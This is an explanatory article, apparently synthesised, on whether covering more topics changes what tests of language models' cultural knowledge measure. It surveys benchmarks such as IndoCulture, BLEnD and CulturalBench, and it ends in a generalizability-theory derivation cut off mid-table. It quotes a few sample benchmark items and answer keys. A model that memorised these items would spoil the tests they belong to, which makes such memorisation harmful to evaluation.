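# Topic breadth in tests of language models' cultural knowledge: does covering more subjects change what is measured?

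## What does a test of cultural knowledge measure, and what is topic breadth?

Cultural knowledge is what a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can correctly say about the practices, norms, objects and shared facts of a group of people. Researchers measure it with questions about subjects such as food, family, religion or work. No test can cover everything the members of a culture know, so test writers choose subjects, and two tests of "Indonesian culture" may cover mostly different ones. Topic breadth means how many subjects a test covers and how evenly its questions are spread over them. Whether greater breadth changes a conclusion about a model depends on the conclusion.

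For *IndoCulture*, Koto, Mahendra and colleagues (2024) recruited two residents from each of eleven Indonesian provinces to write questions about local life on twelve topics. Each question consists of a sentence and three possible continuations. In one, the model has to choose whether Posan and Rita, co-workers in North Sumatra whose mothers share a surname, can marry, can marry if they meet certain requirements, or cannot marry. On questions about customs particular to one province, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, was right 77.3% of the time about food and 63.0% of the time about family relationships. The same model would therefore score about 76% on those two subjects if there were nine food questions for every family question, and about 64% if the proportions were reversed.

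### Benchmarks, items and prompts

A benchmark is a standard test that researchers use to compare models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon of interest. An item is one question in the test, along with the rule for scoring it. The prompt is the whole text the model receives, including any instructions and context around the question. The same item can appear in different prompts, and the choice of prompt can change the score. GPT-4 answered 69.1% of the Indonesian items correctly when the prompt gave no location and 75.9% when it named the province.

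Multiple-choice items are the simplest to score, since a program only compares the chosen letter with the key. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) reproduces an item about which behaviour is unusual in public in the Netherlands: cycling everywhere, using deodorant, tipping generously or talking loudly on the phone. The answer marked correct is tipping generously. Blind guessing earns 25% on four-option items like this one and 33% on the three-option Indonesian items, so a score of 40% is 15 points above chance on the first and 7 points above chance on the second.

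In *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026) created the answer key for an international competition on everyday knowledge by having at least five native speakers per language and region answer each question. The multiple-choice key is the answer with the most votes, so "correct" means agreement with a small panel of local people. That seems to be the only thing it could mean for a question about when people usually eat dinner.

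Free answers take more work to mark. Ousidhoum and colleagues accept a short answer only if it matches one from the panel, after a program removes differences such as accents and word endings. They avoided looser matching because a croissant and a slice of cake are similar, but only one of them may be the local breakfast. Strict matching can also reject correct answers. When one competing team had people re-mark its Persian answers, the human marks were 18 percentage points higher than the automatic ones.

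Alternatively, a second language model can judge the answers. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026) compared five such judges with native-speaker experts on Egyptian and Iraqi material. Four of the five gave higher scores than the experts, by 2.0 to 6.6 points on average, and all five differed more from the experts on cultural questions than on linguistic ones. Only one expert marked each answer, so the experts' scores are noisy too.

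Scoring probably subtly affects which subjects a test includes. Answers such as the name of a dish or an hour of the day are easy to check by matching, while a description of a younger brother's duties to an elder one is hard to check that way.

### Knowledge, competence and alignment

A test item on cultural knowledge has an answer that people in the culture would recognise as right. Ousidhoum and colleagues give the example of asking what time people in a region typically have dinner, to be answered in hours and minutes.

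Cultural competence is the wider ability to use such knowledge appropriately in a task. Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI*, illustrate it with a request to phrase "no worries" for a formal business email in Japanese. A model may be able to explain Japanese honorifics correctly and still produce a literal translation that is too casual. Comparing responses with an answer key is of little use for such an item, and Dev and colleagues expect to need human raters, or judge models trained on human ratings.

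A test score is fairly indirect evidence of competence. Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025) argue in *Meta-Cultural Competence* that a good score shows that a model knows about the cultures in the test, but not how it would cope with an unfamiliar one. Its knowledge of the tested cultures can also be shallower than the score suggests. When Koto and colleagues asked models to explain their choices on 200 sampled items, GPT-4 gave a faulty explanation for a correct answer in 34% of cases, and Llama-3, an open model from Meta, did so in 29%.

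Cultural alignment, unlike cultural knowledge, is how closely a model's stated values or opinions match those of people in a given culture. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) mentions an item in which the model chooses between saving 10 lives in the United States and saving 10 lives in Nigeria. The item has no correct answer, so measuring how well a model aligns with Peruvians requires finding out what Peruvians choose and comparing the model's choice with theirs.

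Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, made comparisons of this kind with the World Values Survey, a large international questionnaire, using ten models, ten countries and twelve subject areas. In the five countries with more ethnic diversity, the models' pooled answer matched the human consensus on every question about religious values and on a quarter of the questions about migration. So the choice of subject matters for alignment as well. But these are values and opinions, and Pothugunta and Lalor warn against reading closer agreement as better cultural knowledge. (They also use "cultural competence" in an older anthropological sense, for how well one respondent's answers agree with the consensus of the group.)

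In practice, alignment and knowledge are hard to separate. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) defines alignment as how well a model reproduces the behaviour of a group that the prompt tells it to play. A model told to answer as a Peruvian needs to know what Peruvians think, but doesn't need to share their views. Pothugunta and Lalor steered their models towards the target country in a similar way. Results like theirs therefore partly reflect knowledge of opinions, but they don't show whether a model knows about customs, such as what Peruvians eat at Easter.

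### Topic breadth and other kinds of variety

A set of prompts can vary in several ways, and topic breadth is only one of them. Suppose the first item is the open-ended question "When do people in Greece typically have dinner?" Here are five ways to add a second item.

| What varies | The second item |
| --- | --- |
| Wording | "At what hour do most Greeks sit down to dinner?" |
| Language | The first question, in Greek |
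| Answer format | The first question, with four clock times to choose from |
| Culture | "When do people in Ethiopia typically have dinner?" |
| Topic | "Whom do Greek families expect to look after an aged parent?" |

The first three additions test the same fact. They are worth having, because a model that gives the right hour for dinner under only one phrasing has not learned it very well, but they don't test anything new about Greece. *CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) counts two items as distinct only if they require different knowledge or different reasoning, so a paraphrase is not a new item.

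Variation of this sort can still change scores a lot. Ousidhoum and colleagues' questions about Ireland covered the same topics in each language and format, but OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 41.0% with short answers in Irish, 60.0% with short answers in English and 91.1% on multiple choice in English.

A test can cover 50 countries but only one subject, and variety of cultures is the kind of variety that people most easily mistake for topic breadth. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024), a survey of more than 90 papers, treats the group of people and the subject matter as separate choices in the design of every study. The survey includes a dataset of stereotypes that spans 178 countries, and Abdoli and colleagues describe another dataset with scenarios from 75 countries, all about social etiquette. Either dataset supports comparisons across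 many countries, but only on one subject.

Evenness is the less visible half of breadth. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *BLEnD-Vis*, a test with text and picture versions of the same questions, cover six topics, but food supplies 30.7% of the items and family 10.6%. Ecologists have a convenient way to put number and evenness into one figure. If $p_t$ is the share of items on topic $t$, the effective number of topics is

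$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_t p_t^2}.$$

A test with six equally sized topics scores 6, and a test with all its items on one topic scores 1. The topic shares in BLEnD-Vis give a score of about 4.9, so it is roughly as broad as a test with five equally sized topics.

A figure like this assumes that the topic labels accurately describe the questions under them, so it can overstate breadth. Tan and colleagues needed answers that a picture could show, which reduced their question templates from 500 to 313 but left all six topic labels in place. The family label, for example, now covers only family questions with picturable answers. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their test leaves out values, norms and social rituals.

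### From a sample of topics to a whole culture

Content validity is the degree to which a test's content represents all the important parts of what it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues list it as one component of construct validity, which is the degree to which a score is good evidence for the claim it is used to support. A driving test that leaves out reversing may measure forward driving accurately, and it has a content validity problem only if the licence also covers reversing.

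Claims about culture nearly always cover more than the test does. Bean and colleagues describe the items in any benchmark as effectively a sample from a much larger set of possible items. For a culture, that larger set has no agreed boundary. Adilazuarda and colleagues found that none of the papers in their survey explicitly defined culture. Instead, the papers used whatever their datasets contained as a proxy for it. Adilazuarda and colleagues consider this sensible because a usable definition is so hard to produce, and ask only that researchers be open about which facets they have studied.

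Concluding that a model knows Indonesian culture because it answered 63% of these family items correctly takes two inferences. The first is from the items to the topic of family, and a larger number of well-chosen family items makes it more reliable. The second is from the topics in the test to those outside it. More family items don't support this second inference, which needs either a wider spread of topics or some reason to believe that the tested topics represent the rest.

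Researchers sometimes give a reason for using one topic to represent a culture. *WikiGap* (2025), which studies differences between the language editions of Wikipedia rather than testing what models know, uses only articles on five dishes. It defends food as a "meaningful proxy for cultural knowledge" because cooking is bound up with regional customs, social history and national identity. This is a fair argument that food is an important part of culture, but it doesn't show that someone who knows a culture's food also knows its rules of inheritance. A food test takes less work than a broad one and is an adequate substitute if models that do well on food reliably do well on everything else. Otherwise, even a precise food test can't show how much a model knows about the rest of a culture.

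If a test has a fixed number of items, covering more topics leaves fewer items for each, and there can be too few to give a dependable score on any one topic. The 2,429 Indonesian items average about 200 for each of the twelve topics, but only about 37 for each of the 66 subtopics into which Koto and colleagues divide those topics.

There is also a more radical objection. 

*'Too much alignment; not enough culture'* (2025) argues that cultural alignment is meaningful only in individual interactions, not as a general property of a model, so even 90% accuracy need not reflect cultural depth. If that is right, no mix of topics would make an overall alignment score meaningful. The objection applies less to tests of factual knowledge, because the usual dinner time in Greece depends little on who is asking.

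### Score levels, rank order and comparisons between cultures

"Does breadth matter?" contains three questions, and a little notation shows why their answers can differ. Let $a_{m,t}$ be the accuracy of model $m$ on topic $t$, and $w_t$ the topic's weight, meaning its share of the overall score. Then

$$S_m = \sum_t w_t\, a_{m,t}.$$

The score level $S_m$ changes with the topic weights whenever some topics are harder than others. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) gives a clear example from recent models, though it measures cultural sensitivity, which is closer to competence than to factual recall. Averaged over ten countries, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 66.7% on food and hospitality and 44.3% on symbolic taboos and gift-giving, and every other model in the comparison also did worst on taboos and gifts. Adding more items about taboos and gifts would therefore lower all the scores. Score levels also depend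 on which items are chosen within each topic. Lin and colleagues discarded every item that all 15 of their model set-ups answered correctly, so their best result of 44.48% partly reflects that rule.

Rank order, the order in which a test places the models, is sturdier. The gap between models A and B is

$$S_A - S_B = \sum_t w_t\,(a_{A,t} - a_{B,t}),$$

and if a topic is equally hard for both, its difficulty cancels out. New weights can reverse the order only if A is ahead on some topics and B on others. The Indonesian results contain such a pair. On province-specific items GPT-4 led Llama-3 on food, 77.3% to 71.8%, and trailed it on family relationships, 63.0% to 66.9%. In a test of those two topics alone, GPT-4 comes out ahead when food makes up more than about 41% of the score. The family lead is slender evidence, though. The plan called for 286 family items in all, some of them did not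 survive checking, and a gap of 3.9 points on so few could easily be luck.

Comparisons between cultures can mislead even with a single model, if a topic is easy for one culture and hard for another. Koto and colleagues separated customs particular to a province from those without such a tie. On food, GPT-4 scored slightly higher on the provincial items, 77.3% against 73.3%, but on family relationships it scored much lower on them, 63.0% against 85.2%. GPT-4 would therefore seem to handle local customs well or badly depending on which of the two topics a test covered. The items without a provincial tie average fewer than 50 per topic, so the size of the reversal is uncertain, but Llama-3 shows the same pattern with smaller gaps, scoring 2 points higher on provincial items about food and 9 points lower on those about family relationships.

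## Which topics do existing tests cover, and how were they chosen?

Published tests of cultural knowledge cover anything from one subject to well over a hundred. FORK (2023) has 184 questions, all about food. BLEnD (2024), a collection of questions about everyday life that Ousidhoum and colleagues extended for their competition, covers six topics. CultureForest (2026), which tests whether models can apply local norms in invented situations, covers eight. CulturALL, by Lin and colleagues, covers 16, and CulturalBench, by Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), covers 17.

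Two groups in China have made layered lists of subjects. *CultureSynth* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides culture into 12 subjects, then 130, then more than 300. *CultureScope* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a different method and lists 140. Tests of a single country can also be fairly broad. *SDUs DAISY* (2026) covers eight areas of Danish culture, and INDICA, the test in *Common to Whom?* (Madhusudan, More and colleagues, 2026), covers eight areas of everyday life in India.

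| Test | Topics | What they are | Items | Where |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FORK | 1 | Food | 184 | 10 countries |
| *BLEnD* | 6 | Food, sport, family, education, work, holidays and leisure | about 52,600, from 500 templates | 16 countries and regions |
| *CultureForest* | 8 | Business, communication, important dates, etiquette, family, greetings, naming, religion | 5,378 | 53 countries and regions |
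| INDICA | 8, divided into 39 | Relationships, education, clothing, food, communication, finance, festivals, transport | 515 | 5 regions of India |
| *SDUs DAISY* | 8 | Areas of the official Danish Culture Canon | 741 | Denmark |
| CulturALL | 16 | Daily life, plus subjects such as finance, health, government and science | 2,610 | 51 regions |
| CulturalBench | 17 | Nine on daily life, four on manners, three on wider society, and "Others" | 1,696 | 45 countries and regions |
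| CultureSynth | 12, then 130, then over 300 | Library subjects such as law, medicine, literature and religion | 19,360 | 7 languages |
| CultureScope | 5, then 18, then 140 | Norms, behaviour, values and social structures | about 44,000 | Chinese and Spanish culture |

Nearly every test in the table measures knowledge. CultureForest and CulturALL also require a model to apply that knowledge to a described situation, so they come closer to measuring competence.

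Topic counts are hard to compare across tests because they are made at different levels of detail. Zhang and colleagues present CultureScope as the most comprehensive framework to date and compare its 140 dimensions with BLEnD's six topics. The 140 dimensions are the finest layer of CultureScope's scheme, while the six topics are BLEnD's broadest headings. The main results for CultureScope give separate scores for only five categories. Counted at its finest layer, the Indonesian test described earlier has 66 topics, not 12. Chiu and colleagues also give two different counts for BLEnD, six topics in their text and five in their comparison table.

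Lists of almost the same length can also cover different subjects. CulturALL has separate headings for finance, health, housing, pets and science that CulturalBench lacks. CulturalBench divides manners into greeting, dining, gifts and visiting, which CulturALL mostly puts under one heading, "Social". A model that knew which gifts to avoid in Russia but not how Russians heat their homes would do better on CulturalBench's list than on CulturALL's. CultureForest has no heading for food or education, and BLEnD has none for religion.

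### What the surveys found

Adilazuarda and colleagues sorted papers published between 2020 and 2024 using an existing list of 21 "semantic domains", areas of vocabulary whose use depends strongly on culture. Of the 55 papers that used some subject matter to represent culture, 25 dealt with emotions and values, 16 with social and political relations, 10 with food and drink, and 8 with basic actions and technology, with some papers in more than one group. They placed no papers in the other 17 domains, and they name kinship, time, quantity, spatial relations and the body among the missing subjects.

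Nearly half of this research concerned values, so it provides evidence about cultural alignment more often than about factual knowledge. Adilazuarda and colleagues attribute the focus on values partly to convenience, since researchers can use existing surveys such as the World Values Survey instead of writing their own questions. Growing interest in AI ethics probably also contributed.

The empty domains make the gap look somewhat larger than it is. The list of 21 domains comes from research on word meanings and includes "function words", which few people would expect a test about customs to cover. Some datasets also cover many subjects without concentrating on any, so they may include a question about duties to an uncle that isn't classified under kinship. Newer tests cover some of the missing subjects. The examples Lin and colleagues give for their topics include childhood vaccination schedules,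 floor numbering in tall buildings, date formats and the units used for distances between cities.

Adilazuarda and colleagues found no work on "aboutness", the term researchers use for the question of which topics people in a culture consider relevant. This gap is harder to fill by adding topic headings, and they thought it was unclear how anyone would build a dataset for it.

A year later, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, examined 20 handpicked benchmarks and found culture treated in four ways: as a body of facts, a set of preferences, something people enact in particular situations, and a source of stereotypes and bias. Most of the prominent benchmarks rely on the first two. This makes factual tests a main type alongside value tests, which fits the new tests in the table above, though a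 handpicked set can't establish a trend. AlKhamissi and colleagues don't count subjects, so their analysis updates the 2024 survey on what kind of thing tests measure, but not on which topics are missing.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also list six recurring flaws. Benchmark designers equate countries with cultures, reduce moral judgement to survey scales, assume consensus where people disagree and strip questions of their context. The other two flaws bear more directly on topics. Many benchmarks draw on Reddit, X or Wikipedia, whose users are mostly Western, male, urban and comfortable online, and the paper finds this skew in every benchmark but one. In 16 of the 21 benchmarks in its table (the paper gives the total as 20), a few annotators represent a whole group. If the paper is right, a benchmark can cover many topics and still reflect only a narrow range of people. The questions under "family",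 for example, might all come from young people in cities.

Researchers still seem to leave such decisions unstated. *CultureMINE* (2026), a more recent survey of language-technology research on culture, notes that researchers often explain only some of their choices about how to model culture, or leave them implicit in the design of a dataset. Dataset designers usually start choosing topics in one of four ways.

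### Fixing the list in advance

The easiest way to choose topics is to fix the list before collecting any questions. For BLEnD, native speakers wrote questions on six preset topics. Contributors then answered questions such as what time people in their country tend to leave work. They worked in batches of 30 questions on one topic and gave a single answer to each question.

Asking people everywhere the same questions makes countries easy to compare. It also makes the test easy to extend. Ousidhoum and colleagues added 17 languages, mostly by translating the existing English questions and asking local people for answers, so they did not have to choose new topics.

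But translation also carries the original choice of subjects into each new language. BLEnD has no heading for religion, so the subject comes up only where someone mentioned it under another heading, such as holidays, and adding a country where religion governs much of daily life does not change that. Chiu and colleagues object to predefined lists because, they argue, such lists tend to consist of universal topics such as dining and can miss things that matter in only one region. Yet they class BLEnD with their own test as "discovery-based", while Ousidhoum and colleagues describe BLEnD's topics as given. Both descriptions are partly right, since the organisers chose the headings and local people chose what to ask under them.

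A fixed list of topics can be long and carefully planned. Zhang and colleagues brought in experts in culture studies to design CultureScope, which has 140 dimensions. They started from the "iceberg" theory of culture, in which visible customs rest on a much larger mass of hidden assumptions and values. The experts' work is expensive but only has to be done once. A program then combines each dimension with the name of a culture to make a web search, such as "Celebration of Festivals in Spanish culture". GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, extracts statements from the resulting pages, and a language model turns these into questions.

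This method could in principle work for any culture, though Zhang and colleagues have so far built datasets only for Chinese and Spanish culture. Their checkers found no errors in at least 97% of the sampled statements, which is good evidence of accuracy but little evidence of coverage. Even if the experts list a hidden assumption as a topic, the test will contain only what someone has written about it on a findable web page.

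### Starting from a catalogue

The Outline of Cultural Materials gives anthropologists a standard way to index what they know about different societies. It divides cultural knowledge into more than 90 major categories and more than 700 subcategories, and researchers use it widely to compare cultures. It appeals to test writers because it already tries to cover every cultural topic.

Madhusudan and colleagues used it for INDICA in several steps:

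1. They chose eight domains of everyday life, partly to match earlier tests of language models.
2. Within these they selected 18 of the Outline's subcategories, looking for ones that were varied enough to support several topics, didn't overlap, and concerned everyday life more than institutions.
3. They gave GPT-4 the Outline's definition of each subcategory and had it propose 8 to 10 specific topics. From these they kept two to four per subcategory, 39 in all.
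4. They wrote a few sample questions for each topic, had GPT-4 write more in the same style, and reviewed the results by hand. This left 611 questions.

Five people from each of five Indian regions then answered all 611 questions, giving 15,275 answers. A question stayed in the test if at least four of the five people from any one region agreed on the answer, which left 515 questions.

The eighteen subcategories are under 3% of the Outline, and people picked them for their suitability as test material, so the catalogue had limited influence on the final selection. One rule required each topic to support at least 15 distinct questions. This is sensible for building a dataset, but it excludes customs that are important and simple. A taboo that takes one sentence to state can't support 15 questions, even if a visitor would fare badly without knowing it.

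The Outline does let readers see which parts of life INDICA leaves out, since they can compare the test's 18 subcategories with the full Outline. Readers can't check a test this way when its writers thought of the topics themselves, because there is no fuller list to compare it with.

Other catalogues are biased in different ways. SDUs DAISY takes its 741 questions from the Danish Culture Canon, an official selection of cultural works from 2006. According to the paper, the canon doesn't represent all of Danish heritage and includes no works newer than that. It is also unlikely to cover everyday habits, such as when Danes eat dinner.

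Zhang and colleagues built the upper layers of CultureSynth by merging five library classification systems. Three are widely used internationally, including the Dewey Decimal Classification, one is Chinese and one is Japanese. Merging them is a clever way to avoid depending on one country's view of knowledge, but library systems classify what people write books about. The 12 main subjects include law, medicine, philosophy and political science, but not food or family, which presumably appear further down.

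CultureForest takes its norms from the Cultural Atlas, a website of expert-checked descriptions of customs around the world. CultureScope uses the same site as one of its sources. Lin and colleagues consulted CulturalBench when they drew up their topics and rewrote some of its questions. The lists in the table are therefore not independent, so a topic's appearance in several of them is weaker evidence of its importance than it may seem.

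### Expanding the list with a language model

A language model can propose hundreds of topics in minutes, at almost no cost. GPT-4 helped propose topics for INDICA, and models did a larger share of this work for other tests.

Lin and colleagues began with a preliminary list of topics drawn from earlier research and their own judgement. They then had GPT-4o merge, refine and expand the topics over several rounds, which produced the 16 topics of CulturALL. They wrote some example scenarios and had the model extend these to ten per topic. Fifteen volunteers used the 160 examples as inspiration for questions based on personal experience. The researchers also used the examples as search terms on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform, and found 3,518 pages about various countries.

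A broad list of topics can easily include questions about values rather than knowledge. One example under "Belief" is whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about letting one person die to save several.

For the most detailed layer of CultureSynth, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 act as a local expert and write topics and keywords for each language. This produced more than 300 topics and an average of over 1,000 keywords per language. A program then searched sources such as Wikipedia, in English and the local language, for a relevant page on each keyword. They dropped keywords without a suitable page, and a model wrote questions and answers from the remaining pages.

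Quantity did not guarantee that the questions were about culture. When native speakers checked 120 question-and-answer pairs in each language, they judged 92% of the Chinese ones culturally relevant, but only 71% of the Arabic ones and 67% of the Korean ones. (People checked the smaller public version, with 4,149 questions, and it has a nearly even spread over the 12 main subjects.)

Topics that never reach the list are a more worrying problem. Chiu and colleagues warn that tests made with synthetic data may reproduce the skew in the data of the models they are supposed to measure. Suppose a model has seen almost nothing about funeral customs in some part of Zimbabwe. If asked for important topics in Zimbabwean culture, it probably won't suggest them. The test then leaves out questions the model would probably get wrong, and its score comes out too high. Human reviewers can't fix this if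 they only choose among the model's suggestions, because they can't add the missing topics.

This is only an argument. To test it, researchers would have to compare a model's list of topics with one that local people wrote independently, then check whether models do worse on the topics that only the people listed. CultureSynth offers a hint at most. GPT-4 wrote its finer topics, and a version of GPT-4o came first among the 14 models tested. GPT-4o may have benefited from topics written by a related model, or it may have been the best of the 14 anyway.

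Lin and colleagues tried each draft question on three models. If two or more got it right, a volunteer tried to make it harder, for instance by replacing Hong Kong with a little-known hiking trail there. This makes the test more likely to cover things that models don't know, but only within the topics already on the list. The sources of the questions are also slanted. The searches on Xiaohongshu were in Chinese for every country, so they favour what Chinese speakers find notable about each one. The volunteers who wrote in Korean, Spanish, English and Japanese were Chinese nationals who had studied those languages for eight to twenty years. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that some topics, languages and regions are underrepresented.

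### Letting local people propose the questions

Chiu and colleagues tried to build CulturalBench without a preset list of topics. They asked people to think of situations from their own experience of their culture, such as the Singaporean habit of reserving a seat with a packet of tissues. An AI assistant turned each idea into a four-option question, which the contributor could edit. The contributor then tried the question on a language model and could make it harder, with suggestions from the platform such as negating the question.

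This produced more than 3,600 questions. After the researchers had removed those with no connection to a particular region, just over 3,000 remained. Chiu and colleagues then recruited five checkers for each of 45 countries and regions through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for research. Checkers had to hold the nationality and to have lived mainly in the place before the age of 18. They could mark several options as correct, say that no option was, or admit that they didn't know. A question survived only if at least four of the five agreed on an answer, and 1,696 questions did. (Chiu and colleagues publish these in an easy and a hard format.)

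After people had written the questions, GPT-4o sorted them under 17 headings, one of which is "Others". So a model was used for this list of topics too, but a labeling mistake only puts a question under the wrong heading and doesn't remove it from the test.

This method has the best chance of the four of finding a subject that no researcher or model would have listed. It is also labour-intensive, because five checkers judged each of about 3,000 questions, making about 15,000 judgements to obtain an average of 38 questions per country or region.

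Chiu and colleagues' test misses some topics because of who took part and what the checkers could agree on. It included only places with at least ten active participants on Prolific, and everyone worked in English. About 98% of the annotators for North Africa were under 40, as were 92% of those for South Asia. People of that age will readily think of dating and offices, but perhaps less readily of inheritance or arranging a funeral.

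The four-out-of-five rule also tends to exclude customs that only part of a country shares. Chiu and colleagues noticed this when people from England couldn't answer questions about Wales, so they sent those questions to a second group of checkers living in Wales. They could do the same for particular groups in the United States, but Prolific didn't let them select people this narrowly in most countries. The rule may exclude many regional customs. In INDICA, 132 questions had a settled answer in each of the five Indian regions, but only 52 had the same answer in all five.

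There was no quota for each topic, so the mix varied by country. Food accounts for 38.9% of the Italian questions and religion for 23.8% of the Israeli ones. Chiu and colleagues see this variation as a strength, because people in different places concentrated on different things. It is also about the closest these tests come to data on aboutness.

These percentages are based on small counts, though, 14 of 36 questions for Italy and 10 of 42 for Israel. If each question were an independent draw, the 95% interval for food's share of the Italian questions would run from about 25% to 55%. The real uncertainty is greater because each contributor could write several questions, so one person with a strong interest in food could shift the share. The percentages also cover only the questions that were kept. Italians may have proposed just as many questions about politics but failed to agree on the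 answers. Contributors were also invited to write questions that would fool a model, which would have steered them away from subjects that models handle well.

Whether a test should follow the topics people happen to bring up depends on whose priorities should count. The uneven mix of topics also complicates comparisons between countries, since a gap between a model's Italian and Israeli scores could partly reflect the difference between questions about food and questions about religion.

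## Why could a narrow set of topics give a wrong score?

Suppose a researcher wants to know how well ten models know Greek culture but tests them only on Greek food. If food is easier than the rest of the culture, every score will be too high, and if food is a particular strength of only some models, the ranking may be wrong. Adding more food questions fixes neither problem. The size of the error depends on a few variances, and statisticians in education worked out how to calculate it decades ago. Their formulas apply to both knowledge scores and alignment scores.

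### Topics as a sample

Generalizability theory treats the conditions of a test as a sample from a larger set of equally acceptable conditions. Brennan (2021), in *Coefficients and Indices in G Theory*, dates its essentials to technical reports from 1960–61, which became three journal articles, each with a different first author: Cronbach, Gleser and Rajaratnam. *Educational Measurement* (2026), a handbook of the field, still lists it as one of three main theories of measurement error.

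Classical test theory splits an observed score into a true score and a single error term. Generalizability theory splits the error by source. Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, explains this with a fictional investigator who measures writing ability. People write essays on several prompts, and several raters mark them. The choice of prompts or raters could change how people rank. The variance due to people doing relatively better on some prompts than others is 0.15, while the variance due to raters favouring different people is 0.04. Adding prompts therefore reduces error more than adding raters.

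In this theory, the people in the example are the object of measurement, and the prompts and raters are facets. The universe is all the prompts and raters that the investigator would accept, and a person's universe score is their average over all of them. In a test of cultural knowledge, the models are the object of measurement, and the topics and items are the facets. A model's universe score is the accuracy it would have across every fair item about every topic that belongs to the culture.

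The investigator decides what the universe contains, and Brennan warns others to check whether it is the universe they care about. A culture has no agreed boundary, so two researchers can correctly calculate different reliabilities from the same answers if one wants to generalize to everyday life and the other to everything from cooking to inheritance law.

### The parts of a score

Let $X_{mti}$ be 1 if model $m$ answers item $i$ on topic $t$ correctly, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

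$$X_{mti} = \mu + M_m + T_t + (MT)_{mt} + e_{mti},$$

where $\mu$ is the average accuracy of all the models over the whole universe. Say this average is 60%, model A is generally 5 points better than average, and food is 8 points easier than the average topic. These figures predict that A will get 73% of food questions right. If its long-run accuracy on food is actually 70%, the missing 3 points are the model-by-topic interaction. Everything that makes A right on one food question and wrong on the next is item-level noise.

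| Part | Effect on score levels | Effect on rank order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model effect, $M_m$ | Sets each model's universe score | Sets the true order |
| Topic effect, $T_t$ | Moves all the scores up or down together | None |
| Model-by-topic interaction, $(MT)_{mt}$ | Moves some scores up and others down | Can reverse the order |
| Item-level noise, $e_{mti}$ | Moves scores at random | Can reverse the order |

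Some of the noise comes from items that are hard for every model. If all the models answer the same items, this lowers all their scores without changing their ranking. Only the noise that differs between models can change the ranking, so from here on, "noise" means that part.

Brennan calls error in comparisons relative error and error in the scores themselves absolute error. Absolute error includes topic difficulty, so it is usually larger. In the writing example, with three prompts and two raters, the standard errors are 0.30 for relative error and 0.35 for absolute error. The gap could be much wider for cultural tests. If the difficulty of topics has a standard deviation of 10 points, a test on one randomly chosen topic will typically make every model's score about 10 points too high or too low. With 12 random topics, the typical error from topic difficulty falls to about 3 points. Supporting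 a claim that a model "knows 70% of Greek culture" therefore takes more topics than supporting a claim that it knows more than another model.

### The generalizability coefficient

Take a test with $k$ topics and $n$ items on each. A model's score is the average of its $kn$ answers, so to find the variance of the scores, one has to ask what averaging does to each part:

1. The model effect is the same in every answer. Averaging leaves its variance, $V_{\text{model}}$, unchanged.
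2. The interaction has one value per topic. Averaging over $k$ independent values divides its variance by $k$. Further items on the same topic only repeat the same value.
3. The noise has a new value for every item, so averaging divides its variance by $kn$.

Topic effects are the same for all the models and add nothing to the differences between them. The variance of the observed scores across models is therefore

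$$V_{\text{model}} + \frac{V_{\text{model}\times\text{topic}}}{k} + \frac{V_{\text{noise}}}{kn}.$$

The generalizability coefficient is the share of this variance that comes from lasting differences between models:

$$G = \frac{V_{\text{model}}}{V_{\text{model}} + \dfrac{V_{\text{model}\times\text{topic}}}{k} + \dfrac{V_{\text{noise}}}{kn}}.$$

*A taxonomy of reliability indices for cluster‐level constructs*, which applies the theory to teachers' ratings of schools, interprets this number as a measure of how well the order of the schools would hold up if different teachers answered different items. Likewise, if $G$ is 0.63 for a cultural test, the scores from two such tests, each with its own random draw of topics and items, should correlate at about 0.63.

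The formula assumes that all topics are the same size. If their sizes differ, the interaction term shrinks by a factor of the effective number of topics instead of $k$, so the six uneven topics in Tan and colleagues' test would count as about 4.9.

Now suppose that the test has only one topic. As the number of items grows without limit, the noise disappears, but the interaction doesn't:

$$G \to \frac{V_{\text{model}}}{V_{\text{model}} + V_{\text{model}\times\text{topic}}}.$$

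However many questions it has, a one-topic test can't separate a model's general knowledge of a culture from its particular strength in that topic. A million food questions would measure almost exactly how good each model is at food, but not how much of that ability comes from knowing the culture in general.

In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) derived and measured the same kind of ceiling for benchmarks in which a language model grades the answers. Compared with other judges, each judge favors some systems over others. Adding questions can't reduce this system-by-judge interaction, because each judge has the same preferences on every question, so the only way to reduce it is to add judges. Anand says the formula follows from standard algebra and presents the measurement as the new contribution.

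Nine judges scored systems from 0 to 5 on four sets of questions. With a single judge and unlimited questions, the coefficient levelled off between 0.60 and 0.79, depending on the set. Among only the six current judges, the ceilings were between 0.80 and 0.93. In a smaller experiment where the judge chose the better of two answers, the ceiling was 0.99. An interaction always creates a ceiling, but the ceiling can be high enough not to matter, and the same must be true of topics.

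### A worked example

In an invented example, a test has 600 items and $V_{\text{model}}$ is 0.0040, so the models' universe scores have a standard deviation of about 6 points. The interaction variance is 0.0020, which means that a model's accuracy on a topic typically differs by about 4.5 points from the accuracy expected given its general ability and the topic's difficulty. The noise variance is 0.20, which is large because a single answer is either right or wrong.

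The table also shows how often a model whose universe score is 5 points higher than another's would still get the lower score, assuming roughly normal errors.

| Topics | Items per topic | $G$, interaction 0.0020 | Wrong order | $G$, interaction 0.0002 | Wrong order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 600 | 0.63 | 23% | 0.88 | 6% |
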